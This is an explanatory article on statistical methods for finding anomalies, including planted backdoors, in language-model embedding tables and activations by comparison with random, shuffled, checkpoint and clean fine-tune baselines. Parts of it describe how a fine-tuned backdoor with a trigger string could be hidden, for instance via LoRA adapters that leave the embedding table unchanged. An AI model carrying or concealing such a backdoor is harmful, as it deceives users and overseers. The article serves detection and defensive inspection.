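# Finding anomalies in a language model's embedding space by comparison with a baseline

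## What an embedding space is and what counts as an anomaly in it

The embedding space of a language model is the space of vectors, or long lists of numbers, in which the model represents text. The model's weights include a vector for each entry in its vocabulary, and every layer of the network computes further vectors from these. After training, words with similar meanings lie near one another, and untrained entries tend to lie apart from the rest. Some patterns in the vectors may also come from deliberate tampering, since anyone who can retrain a model can hide a behaviour in it. An inspector can look for these anomalies by measuring a property of the vectors and comparing the result with a baseline, which is the distribution the measurement would have if nothing unusual were present.

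### Tokens, tables and layers

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small is a convenient example because it is open and much studied. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* as the smallest of four models, with 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The same dictionary word can have more than one token. In an example from Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. The model's weights include a separate vector for each token.

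The embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, is a matrix with V rows, one per token, and d columns. For GPT-2 small, V = 50,257 and d = 768, which makes about 38.6 million numbers, roughly a third of the model's parameters. To process token 15496, the model looks up the row with that number. This row (plus, in GPT-2, a vector for the token's position in the text) is the starting value of the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the stream at each text position as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding matrix, converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

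A tied model uses its embedding table as its unembedding matrix. GPT-2 is tied, and Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows how to check this in a few lines of code. Most models with many billions of parameters keep the two matrices separate. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. Qwen3 models are tied at sizes up to 4 billion parameters and untied at 8 billion and above.

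A tied embedding table resembles an untied model's output matrix more than its embedding table. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied, which also used different versions of the training data. They fitted the best linear map between the runs' matrices, then measured the cosine of the angle between each token's two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The tied table matched the untied output matrix with an average cosine of 0.719 and the untied embedding table with an average of 0.525. During the first thousand training steps of a tied model, about 70% of the gradient (the correction signal) reaching the shared table came from its use as the output matrix. An inspector therefore can't assume that structure which is normal in GPT-2's tied table is also normal in the embedding table of an untied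 model.

Both matrices consist of stored weights, which stay fixed after training. An activation is a vector that the model computes at some layer while reading a text, so it changes with the text. The table has the same row for " bank" in every sentence, but the residual stream at that token after the sixth layer differs between a sentence about a river bank and one about a savings bank. For a text of n tokens, GPT-2 small produces 13 sets of n such vectors, one before the first layer and one after each of the 12 layers. All these vectors have 768 coordinates, and many authors call them all "embeddings". Elhage and colleagues avoid the word for the residual stream, partly because the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens. They also observe that, apart from the normalisation step before each layer, the stream has no preferred axes, since rotating it together with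 every matrix that interacts with it doesn't change the model's behaviour. This is a reason to prefer quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as lengths and angles, to the value of any single coordinate.

### By-products, meaning and planted features

Unusual structure in these vectors may be a by-product of training, it may carry meaning the model has learned, or someone may have put it there.

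The most pervasive by-product is probably the effect of token frequency. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites Mu and Viswanath's 2018 finding that word vectors share a dominant mean direction and a few other strong directions, which encode how common a word is rather than what it means. This lopsidedness is called anisotropy. Among the six current models in that comparison, GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times the anisotropy of the next highest. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes vectors crowding into a narrow cone, and tracks the embedding tables of several models across checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and a token's average distance from its own mean position. The effect was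 much weaker in EuroBERT, whose developers had balanced its training data across languages; the correlation was −0.2 for one size and +0.1 for another. Bernas and colleagues also report that early work treated anisotropy as a defect because it distorts similarity comparisons, while later work argues that a perfectly even spread can be incompatible with useful clusters. An inspector doesn't need to settle this dispute, because healthy models show anisotropy whether or not it is a defect.

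Token frequency also affects vector length, in a direction that depends on the table. Earlier studies cited by Bernas and colleagues found that frequent tokens had shorter vectors. In OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, Lopardo and colleagues found that length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell, in both the tied table and the untied output matrix. At that stage, the untied embedding table had hardly changed from its random starting values.

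Some rows in an embedding table are padding and correspond to no token. In *several concerns about tokenizer and model embedding*, a thread on a Qwen model's discussion page, yinanxu asked why the table had 151,936 rows for 151,851 tokens. The developers answered that they round the number up to a multiple of 128 for speed, and that the 85 extra rows have no use. In *Why 72B model has different vocab size comparing with other models?*, Mikasaka noticed that a larger model in the same family had 152,064 rows. Its vocabulary was the same, and the extra padding was there to help with training across many devices.

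As Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*, what happens to an unused row depends on the type of table. In an untied embedding table, each training text adjusts only the rows of tokens it contains. An unused row therefore keeps its small initial value, unless training includes weight decay, which gradually shrinks it toward zero. In an output matrix or a tied table, every row takes part in every prediction, and training pushes down the scores of tokens that are never the right answer. This moves all the unused rows in a similar direction, so they become nearly parallel. A tight cluster of nearly parallel vectors may therefore look suspicious but contain only padding or under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that the training text rarely or never contained.

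Learned meaning also produces clusters. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared distances between rows with human ratings of word similarity and with grammatical categories, at 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. Agreement with one standard set of ratings came close to its final level within 10,000 steps, and agreement with the linguistic measures in general peaked at around 15% of training. Rows for common words such as "the" settled first, while rows for rare words kept some trace of their random initial values. Compact groups of tokens are therefore expected in a trained table, and the obvious check is whether a group's members have similar meanings.

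A planted feature is structure that someone put into a model on purpose. The main worry is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model could normally write sound code but insert a security hole when a request contains a certain odd string. Someone can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training a finished base model further on a smaller set of examples. Some of these examples would pair the trigger with the unwanted response. Most fine-tuning has ordinary purposes. A clean fine-tune is a base model fine-tuned on ordinary data, with nothing planted.

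A LoRA adapter reduces how many numbers fine-tuning has to train. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, so training adjusts only B and A. For a 768 × 768 matrix and an inner width of 8, there are 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824, and the change to W can act along at most eight independent directions. If the adapter sits only on matrices inside the layers, the embedding table remains identical to the base model's. An inspector looking for a backdoor planted this way therefore has to examine the weight difference (the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights) or the activations.

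### Lengths and angles in high dimension

The plainest baseline is a table of random numbers. Take a vector with d independent coordinates, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its squared length is a sum of d squares and has mean dσ². If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, each square has variance 2σ⁴, so the squared length has standard deviation σ²√(2d). Taking the square root divides a small deviation by twice the length:

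σ²√(2d) / (2σ√d) = σ/√2 ≈ 0.7σ

Lengths therefore cluster near σ√d, with a spread of about 0.7σ that does not grow with d. For σ = 1, *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) shows that the average length differs from √d by at most 1/√d and that the variance never exceeds 2. Vaswani's lecture slides, *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML*, bound the probability that a length differs from √d by more than t. The bound does not depend on d and falls off like exp(−ct²), where c depends on how heavy the tails of the coordinates are.

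For d = 768, the typical length is 27.7σ and the spread is about 0.7σ, or 2.6% of the length. GPT-2's default settings draw initial weights with σ = 0.02, so before training nearly every row has a length between 0.51 and 0.60. The factor 0.7 is for normally distributed coordinates. It would be about 0.45 for coordinates spread evenly over an interval, and higher than 0.7 for heavy-tailed ones.

In high dimensions, the angles between random vectors also concentrate near 90°. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) treats one of two random vectors as the north pole, without loss of generality because all directions are equally likely. If the other vector is scaled to length 1, the cosine between the two is its coordinate along the polar axis. The squares of its d coordinates sum to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For large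 d, the cosine's distribution is close to normal, as a short derivation in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019) shows.

If the rows were random, the cosine between two of them would have a standard deviation of 0.036 at d = 768, so about two thirds of all pairs would be within roughly 2° of a right angle. A random table of GPT-2's size would have 1.26 billion pairs of rows, and the largest cosine among them would be only about 0.2.

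Random rows also mostly cancel when averaged, so the mean of all 50,257 would be about √50,257 ≈ 224 times shorter than a typical row. In trained tables, the mean is much longer relative to a typical row because anisotropy gives the rows a shared direction. *Kronecker Embeddings* therefore subtracts the mean vector before computing any cosine.

### The inspector's question as a hypothesis test

To turn a suspicion into a test, the inspector chooses a statistic, a number computed from the vectors such as the length of a row or the cosine between two rows, and a baseline for it. If the statistic has mean μ and standard deviation s under the baseline, an observed value t has the z-score

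z = (t − μ) / s

which counts how many standard deviations t lies from the baseline's mean. In a freshly initialised GPT-2 table, for example, a row of length 0.60 has a z-score of about 3.2. When the z-score is large in either direction, the baseline would seldom produce such a value, and the inspector rejects it. How large is large enough depends on the number of tests. In a table of 50,257 rows, about 136 would lie more than three standard deviations out by chance alone, if the statistic is normally distributed.

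Anisotropy alone can produce a very large z-score, even if nobody has tampered with the model. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports cosines between vocabulary vectors for gte-base, a model that turns whole texts into vectors for search and comparison, also with d = 768. The cosines average 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.026. Measured against random vectors, an ordinary pair of gte-base tokens therefore has a z-score of about 21. Conversely, a pair with cosine 0 would be typical of random vectors but about 30 standard deviations below the average for gte-base's vocabulary vectors.

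Rejecting a baseline shows that the data differ from it, but not why. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested individual tokens in GPT-2 and three other models against the baseline assumption that the other tokens around a given token form a smooth, regular surface. They rejected this assumption at a significance level of 0.001. In GPT-2, the irregular tokens were ones that can only begin a word. Robinson and colleagues suggest that such irregularities may reflect words with several meanings, which is plausible, but the test measures only geometry and cannot confirm this. The test did not reject the baseline for the token "#" in GPT-2, but they do not infer from this that its surroundings are regular.

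Almost any trained model's embedding table will differ from a random one, because a random table doesn't reflect harmless influences such as token frequency and meaning. To distinguish tampering from these influences, the inspector needs a baseline that also reflects them, such as the other rows of the same table, an earlier checkpoint or a set of clean fine-tunes.

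## Choosing the baseline

Every baseline keeps some properties of the model under inspection and randomises or replaces the rest. If the model differs from the baseline, the difference must come from chance or from properties the baseline doesn't keep. A table of independent random numbers keeps only the size of the real embedding table and the spread of its entries, so almost anything could explain the difference. A set of clean fine-tunes keeps the architecture, the base model's training and the usual effects of fine-tuning, which leaves far fewer explanations. Baselines that keep more properties are harder to obtain.

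| Baseline | Question | Access needed | Cost | Mistaken conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian numbers | Is there any structure at all? | Size and spread of the table | Seconds | Structure is suspicious in itself |
| Same architecture, random weights | Did training produce the structure? | Architecture and sample texts | From one pass through the model to hundreds of GPU hours | Whatever training produced is suspicious |
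| Gaussian numbers with the table's mean and covariance | Is there structure beyond the shared directions? | The table | Seconds to minutes | Clusters of related words are planted |
| Shuffled inputs or labels | Does the result depend on word order, or on which label belongs to which vector? | Stored vectors, or the ability to run the model | Low | A reaction to scrambled text reveals a trigger |
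| Rest of the same table | Is this row unlike the others? | The table | Seconds to minutes | A rare token or padding row is a sign of tampering |
| Base checkpoint | What did fine-tuning change? | Weights of the exact base model | One download and a subtraction | Every change is suspicious, or the base is clean |
| Clean fine-tunes | Is the change unusual for fine-tuning? | Several trustworthy fine-tunes of the same base | Many downloads or training runs | Unusual but harmless training data is a backdoor |

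### Baselines from a single table

A table of independent Gaussian numbers is most useful for checking the inspector's method. If a test with a stated false-alarm rate of 1% flags 10% of the rows in such a table, the test is faulty. A difference from this baseline is weak evidence about a trained model, as the cosines in gte-base showed.

A better random table has the same mean and covariance as the real one. The inspector computes the mean row μ and the d × d covariance matrix Σ, finds a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, and generates each artificial row as μ + Lg, where g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The artificial table then has the same dominant directions as the real one, so most of the anisotropy no longer counts as a difference. Structure that a mean and a covariance can't describe, such as tight clusters or a few rows far from all the others, still counts as a difference,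 even though a healthy table has plenty of it too.

Matching the covariance also hides some anomalies. A matrix's singular values measure the strengths of its independent directions. Once the mean row has been subtracted, the squared singular values are proportional to the eigenvalues of Σ, so an artificial table with the same Σ has nearly the same singular values. If someone planted a strong extra direction in the real table, the baseline would contain it too. Testing singular values therefore requires a different baseline.

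Randomly shuffling the rows of the embedding table among tokens gives a baseline that keeps every length and angle but removes any relation between a row and its token's meaning. The inspector can use it to test whether the tokens in a cluster are more alike in meaning than a random group of the same size, but not whether the cluster is unusually tight. For activations, the inspector can shuffle the words of the input, or the labels on a set of texts, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical testing, lists such controls among those that need at most one pass through the model. But scrambled text is unusual input, which may itself affect the activations.

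The same paper suggests applying a random rotation to the vectors. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so this baseline is useful only for testing claims about particular coordinates, such as the claim that coordinate 138 has a special role.

The rest of the table is a convenient baseline for a single row, because all the rows come from the same training run and share its anisotropy. The inspector can compare the row's length, or its distance from its nearest neighbours, with the same quantity for every other row. Rare tokens and padding will look odd even in a model that hasn't been tampered with. Comparing a row only with tokens of similar frequency would remove much of that effect, but it requires token counts from the training data, which outsiders seldom have. The comparison also becomes weaker as more rows are altered. One altered row hardly moves the table's average, but several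 thousand pull the average towards them and widen the spread, so each looks less unusual.

### Baselines from other models

To study activations, an inspector can run the same texts through the trained network and a copy with random weights. Both networks have the same tokenizer and arrangement of layers, and receive the same patterns in the text, so a pattern that appears in both sets of activations isn't evidence that someone planted anything. The inspector can also randomise only the layers and keep the trained embedding table, to separate what the layers compute from what the table already stores.

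The base checkpoint is a much closer comparison for a fine-tuned model. Subtracting its weights removes token frequency effects, learned meanings and padding, to the extent that fine-tuning didn't change them. The inspector needs the exact base model, and harmless fine-tuning changes weights too. If the base model already had the backdoor, the subtraction also removes it from the difference. For a model trained from scratch, the nearest equivalent is an earlier checkpoint from the same run. Pythia and OLMo have public intermediate checkpoints, but most models don't.

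A population of clean fine-tunes also shows how much, and in which directions, harmless fine-tuning usually changes the base. The inspector can then check whether the suspect's change is larger than usual or of a different kind. To do this, the inspector needs several models that share the suspect's base and some reason to believe they are clean. The models also need to vary, including in how far unrelated fine-tunes agree with one another. If all the clean models learned from English chat data, a harmless model fine-tuned on Finnish legal texts could look the most suspicious.

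### How random networks can look meaningful

Random-weight networks deserve the most attention here because their activations can produce convincing patterns. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. An encoder converts the activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, then keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder multiplies each remaining latent by its own direction and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts until the sum is close to the original activation. Heap and colleagues used k = 32 and 64 times as many latents as the activation has coordinates, so an activation with 768 coordinates would have 49,152 latents. Researchers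 hope that each latent responds to one recognisable thing in the text.

Heap and colleagues trained these autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training;
- a re-randomised model, in which Gaussian numbers replaced every weight and matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix;
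- a re-randomised model that kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices;
- a control with all the trained weights, but with fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored the latents. It read passages in which a latent was active and wrote an explanation of what the latent responded to. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were on the right tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

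For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained model and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues also give details of 16 randomly sampled latents per version, whose scores average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.84 for the step-0 model and 0.49 for the control. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

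In layer 24 of a fully re-randomised model, one latent responded to the word "vegetables" and scored 0.96. Random layers distort a token's vector, but in a similar way each time the token occurs, so an autoencoder can still recognise it. The control removes this consistency, and its scores fall to chance even though its layers are fully trained. This suggests that the random models' high scores came largely from regularities in the text. Heap and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on chess, where autoencoders did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones. They point out that useful chess concepts, unlike many word meanings, needn't be rare in the data.

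Heap and colleagues did separate the models with a different measurement, the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. Entropy is low if a latent responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. It stayed low in the random models but rose from layer to layer in the trained model, as latents came to respond to broader categories such as parts of surnames. Among the printed examples from layer 16 onwards, it averages 0.52 for the trained model and 0.09 for the step-0 model. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. The trained model was distinctive in having latents with both high entropy and good explanations.

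The choice of random numbers also matters. In larger models, the re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 version did on some measures, perhaps because they kept the size of the trained weights. In a side experiment, Heap and colleagues fitted autoencoders to word vectors and to Gaussian numbers with the same mean and variance. Passing either set through a small random network made it easier to describe with a few active latents. A random network can therefore add apparent structure even to noise, which makes it a stricter baseline than Gaussian numbers for this kind of measurement. It can also require a lot of computation, because the whole analysis has to be repeated on each network. The final experiments took 435 hours on an A100 GPU, 350 of them for the largest model.

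*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related experiment that randomised parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. In some versions the directions were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the rest of the autoencoder. The researchers drew these directions either uniformly or from a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of real activations. Matching the covariance gave a stronger baseline when the decoder was fixed, but uniform directions gave a stronger one when the encoder was fixed.

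*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that the partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. In a follow-up on Gemma and Llama models, however, full training had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons may have been too weak to show a difference, because each version had only three training runs.

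### A test against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights. When the model was given 300 film reviews, several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. Other false findings remain after the correction because their effects are larger than guessing would produce, even though they are ordinary for a random network.

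The proposed remedy is to run the entire analysis on many random networks. The inspector first picks a statistic T, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and computes its value for the trained network. The next step is to build B networks with the same architecture and new random weights, repeat the analysis on each, and count how many reach a value of T at least as high. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

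If the trained network were just another random one, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks. Ignoring ties, it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1), so this is the smallest p-value the test can give. The minimum is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and about 0.0099 with 100. The test doesn't assume that T is normally distributed, whereas calculating a p-value from a z-score often does.

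The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. High accuracy suggests that the activations contain information about the property. In one experiment, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the average activation for each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialised copies, although the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. As with the random Pythia models, the random copies probably did well because every word still had its own consistent vector, and a probe can learn which words people use to praise a film.

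In a second experiment, which predicted each word's part of speech, only the middle layers of BERT did better than the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already available from the token's identity and random layers preserve it. The comparison with random networks measures what training added, which may be little even when the activations contain a lot of information about part of speech.

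The third experiment is the most relevant to embedding tables. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. This time the 100 random versions kept the trained embedding table and had random weights only in the layers. Before the first layer, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in location, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained layers raised it slightly, to about 25 standard deviations above the result for random layers. So the table stores the rough locations of places, and an inspector who compared the final activations only with guessing would wrongly attribute all of that information to the layers.

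### A measurement that separates trained from random

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, report a much clearer difference between trained and random networks. Their method uses only the sign of each coordinate of an activation. They run every vocabulary token through the model on its own and record which coordinates are positive. Then they take a concept, such as animals or emotions, with 50 hand-picked tokens. If a coordinate is positive for a share a of these tokens and a share b of the other tokens, its score for the concept is

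(1 + |a − b|) / 2

A coordinate's score is 0.5 if its sign is unrelated to the concept, and 1 if its sign separates the two groups perfectly. The concept's score is that of its highest-scoring coordinate.

As a control, they repeated the procedure on models with random weights. The average score over 175 concepts was 0.61 for a random Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.80 for the trained one, compared with 0.60 and 0.76 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.68 and 0.84 for Mistral 7B. No concept reached their threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen and Gemma models, and only 11 did in the random Mistral model. They also searched for concepts without a list, starting from 200 tokens in each random model. This gave one result in total, a meaningless group that included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

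The random scores are above 0.5 mainly because the method picks the best of thousands of coordinates. If all the signs were coin flips, *a* would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/50) ≈ 0.071 with 50 tokens, so a coordinate's score would typically be about 0.035 away from 0.5 before taking the absolute value. Qwen 3.5-4B has 2,560 coordinates, and the largest of that many deviations averages about 3.7 standard deviations, so the best score by chance would be about 0.63. Nalagatla and colleagues also measured chance directly by scoring random groups of 50 tokens in the trained models. The 95th percentile of these scores was between 0.63 and 0.65. The random Qwen and Gemma models therefore show no sign of containing the concepts. Mistral's 0.68 is slightly higher, which Nalagatla and colleagues attribute to similarities between input embeddings.

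This control used one set of random weights per model, so it doesn't show how much the random scores vary. The trained scores are also higher in the paper's main results, at 0.85 to 0.88 for the same three models. Even so, the gap between trained and random scores is large and in the same direction for all three models.

The result doesn't contradict that of Heap and colleagues, because the two scores measure different properties. A latent can get a high explanation score by responding to one token, and even a random network gives each token a recognisable vector. A high concept score requires many different tokens, such as "cat", "horse" and "eagle", to share a sign in the same coordinate. Training encourages related words to do this, whereas random weights would produce it only by chance. The entropy measurement is consistent with this, since the random Pythia models mostly lacked latents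 that both responded to a variety of tokens and had a clear explanation.

Nalagatla and colleagues also plotted all the coordinates of the residual stream across the layers and saw a widening, diamond-shaped lattice that looked the same for every prompt. Random language, vision and audio models produced it too, so the overall pattern can't be attributed to training, though training made the lattice narrower in places and less symmetrical.

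### Why a random baseline mostly detects training

The trained Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models all scored far above their random versions, though there is no reason to think that anyone had tampered with them. The main weakness of random baselines for finding planted features is that nearly everything a model has learned will stand out against them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes ruling out patterns that random networks share as "a low bar", though a pattern that fails this test deserves little further attention.

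The z-scores show the problem. Suppose a statistic averages m₀ in random networks, with standard deviation s₀, and m₁ in clean trained models, with standard deviation s₁. If tampering adds an amount δ to the statistic of an otherwise typical trained model, its z-scores against the two baselines are

against random networks: (m₁ − m₀ + δ) / s₀

against clean trained models: δ / s₁

Suppose a statistic averages 0.60 in random networks, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.80 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A tampered model with a value of 0.86 has a z-score of 26 against the random networks, but a typical clean model also has a z-score of 20. Against the clean models, the tampered model has a z-score of 3 and the typical one 0. The second comparison is more informative because it excludes the difference between trained and random networks.

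The ranking test also works with clean fine-tunes in place of random networks. The inspector computes the statistic for the suspect and for n clean models, then counts how many of the clean models are at least as extreme as the suspect. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 clean fine-tunes, and 0.01 requires at least 99. Random networks are easy to produce, but clean fine-tunes of a particular base may not exist, and training them can be costly. The test also assumes that a clean suspect is equally likely to land at any rank. A different learning rate, a longer training run or unusual subject matter could each make a clean suspect rank as the most extreme, so the clean models should match the suspect in these respects as closely as possible.

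## Plotting the embedding table beside its baseline

Plots are a natural first step because they need only the embedding table and a little computing. For each plot of the real table, the inspector makes the same plot for a matched random table, which has the same V and d and contains independent Gaussian numbers with the mean and standard deviation σ of the real entries. The inspector has to measure σ on the trained table because training changes it. In a 138-million-parameter model trained for *Kronecker Embeddings*, σ rose from 0.020 to 0.026 in about 10,000 steps, so a baseline with the initial value would make nearly every trained row look too long.

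### Row lengths and single coordinates

The first plot is a histogram of the lengths of the table's V rows. For a random table with d = 768, it is a narrow spike, since the lengths vary by only about 2.6%. A trained table usually gives a wider hump, mainly because length depends on token frequency. A separate spike suggests a group of nearly identical rows, such as padding. Rows with lengths close to zero are worth checking with the single-token tests described later.

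BERT's table contains both shapes. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) counts 29,528 valid tokens and 994 invalid ones in its vocabulary, and describes two collections of rows. In one, the average row has length 1.154. Subtracting it from each row leaves remainders with an average length of 0.125, so these rows are almost copies of a single vector. The standard deviation of the remainders' lengths is 0.003, or 2.4% of their average, which is similar to what Gaussian noise would give. In the other collection, the average row has length 0.937, and the remainders have an average length of 1.176 with a standard deviation of 16%. The near-copies are probably the invalid tokens. In a histogram of row lengths for the whole table, they would form a spike at about 1.16 beside a broad hump around 1.5.

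Some groups don't show up in this histogram. GPT-2 small has a tight clump of tokens that seem to come from web-page code and product listings. Their rows are short and almost equal in length, but many other rows are about as short. The clump is visible only in a scatter plot of length against coordinate 138.

The second plot overlays a histogram for each of the d columns. In a random table of GPT-2's size, the column means differ by about σ/√50,257 ≈ 0.0045σ and the standard deviations by about 0.3%, so the 768 curves are practically indistinguishable. Most columns of the real table also have roughly the same distribution. A few have means far from zero, in either direction, and a smaller spread. These are mostly the coordinates in which GPT-2's position vectors vary most. Training may have kept token information out of the coordinates that carry position, although this wouldn't explain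 the non-zero means. Coordinate 138, however, has little position information and an unusually large spread. Its value tends to be higher for common tokens, so it probably reflects token frequency.

An outlier dimension is a coordinate with values far outside the usual range. The term mostly refers to activations, and Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) has histograms of them. In GPT-2 medium, the residual stream values in the first layer and near the middle of the network are nearly Gaussian, except for a few extreme ones. In GPT-2 small, the extremes come from the same two coordinates, one positive and one negative, across different tokens and layers. Conjecture doesn't know what they are for, but setting them to zero substantially worsens the model's predictions. A single outlier dimension is therefore normal in a healthy model, and one absent from the base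 model would be more interesting.

Conjecture found no such outliers in GPT-2's weight matrices, whose histograms look Gaussian. A Gaussian-looking histogram doesn't show that a matrix is random, because shuffling all the entries would destroy every relation between rows but leave the histogram unchanged. The singular values of these matrices differ clearly from those of random Gaussian matrices.

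### The matrix as a picture

A heat map colours each entry of the table by its value, so it shows how the values are arranged, which a histogram does not. A random table looks like even speckle, whereas GPT-2's table has long stripes, each following one coordinate across all the tokens. The stripes are the columns with non-zero means, so they add no evidence if the inspector has already noticed those columns in the histograms.

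The table has 38.6 million entries, several times the number of pixels on a large screen, so the software has to show a slice or average neighbouring cells. Averaging over 100 tokens makes the speckle ten times fainter and leaves the stripes at full strength. It also hides any single altered row, so the inspector needs a full-resolution slice to see one. GPT-2's tokenizer tends to give common tokens low numbers, so a gradual change of colour along the token axis may reflect how common the tokens are. Padding usually comes at the end, where it can look like a uniform block.

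### The shared direction and how to remove it

The column means together make up the mean row, μ, and subtracting it removes the stripes. It also removes the part of anisotropy that comes from a direction common to most vectors. To see how much this matters, write each row as μ + rᵢ, where the remainders rᵢ average to zero. The dot product of two different rows then averages about ‖μ‖², while a row's squared length averages ‖μ‖² + R², where R² is the average squared length of the remainders. If the rows have similar lengths, the average cosine between them is approximately

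‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + R²)

The share of the rows' squared length that lies in the common direction is practically zero in a random table. *Sticking to the Mean* reports average cosines of 0.81 for the text-embedding model instructor-large and 0.26 for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, so this share can vary widely between healthy models.

The length of μ alone can mislead, as the six models in *Kronecker Embeddings* show:

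| Model | Average cosine between rows | Length of the mean row |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The claim that GPT-OSS-120B has about 60 times the anisotropy of the next model is based on the length of the mean row and excludes SmolLM2. GPT-OSS has an average cosine of 0.05, so its rows must be about 100 long, and the shared direction accounts for only a twentieth of their squared length. Measured by average cosine, SmolLM2 is the most anisotropic of the six models. Bernas and colleagues also warn that some published conclusions about anisotropy depend on fragile measures of it.

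A row's nearest neighbours are easier to interpret after the mean is subtracted. In the six trained tables, about half of a test word's five nearest neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation. For "run" in DeepSeek-V3, all five were. In Gaussian tables of the same shape, the nearest neighbours were unrelated tokens. Small, tight groups of these variants are therefore normal in a trained table and will appear in any plot based on neighbours.

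Some researchers also remove the few strongest remaining directions. An inspector who does this should look at the removed directions separately, because a planted feature could be one of them.

### Projection onto principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the centred rows vary most, then the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to it, and so on. The usual plot projects each row onto the first two directions, without bending or stretching the table. In a random table with 768 columns, each direction accounts for about 1/768 of the variance, so the first two account for only about 0.3% and the plot shows a round, featureless cloud. A trained table can have more variance in the leading directions, which the singular value tests measure, or its cloud can have clumps, arms or gaps.

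If GPT-2's table isn't centred, the first direction almost coincides with the mean row, so anisotropy takes up one axis of the plot. The tokens form two separate clouds along the next two directions, one of tokens that begin with a space and one of tokens that don't. This differs greatly from a random table, but it reflects only how the tokenizer divides text.

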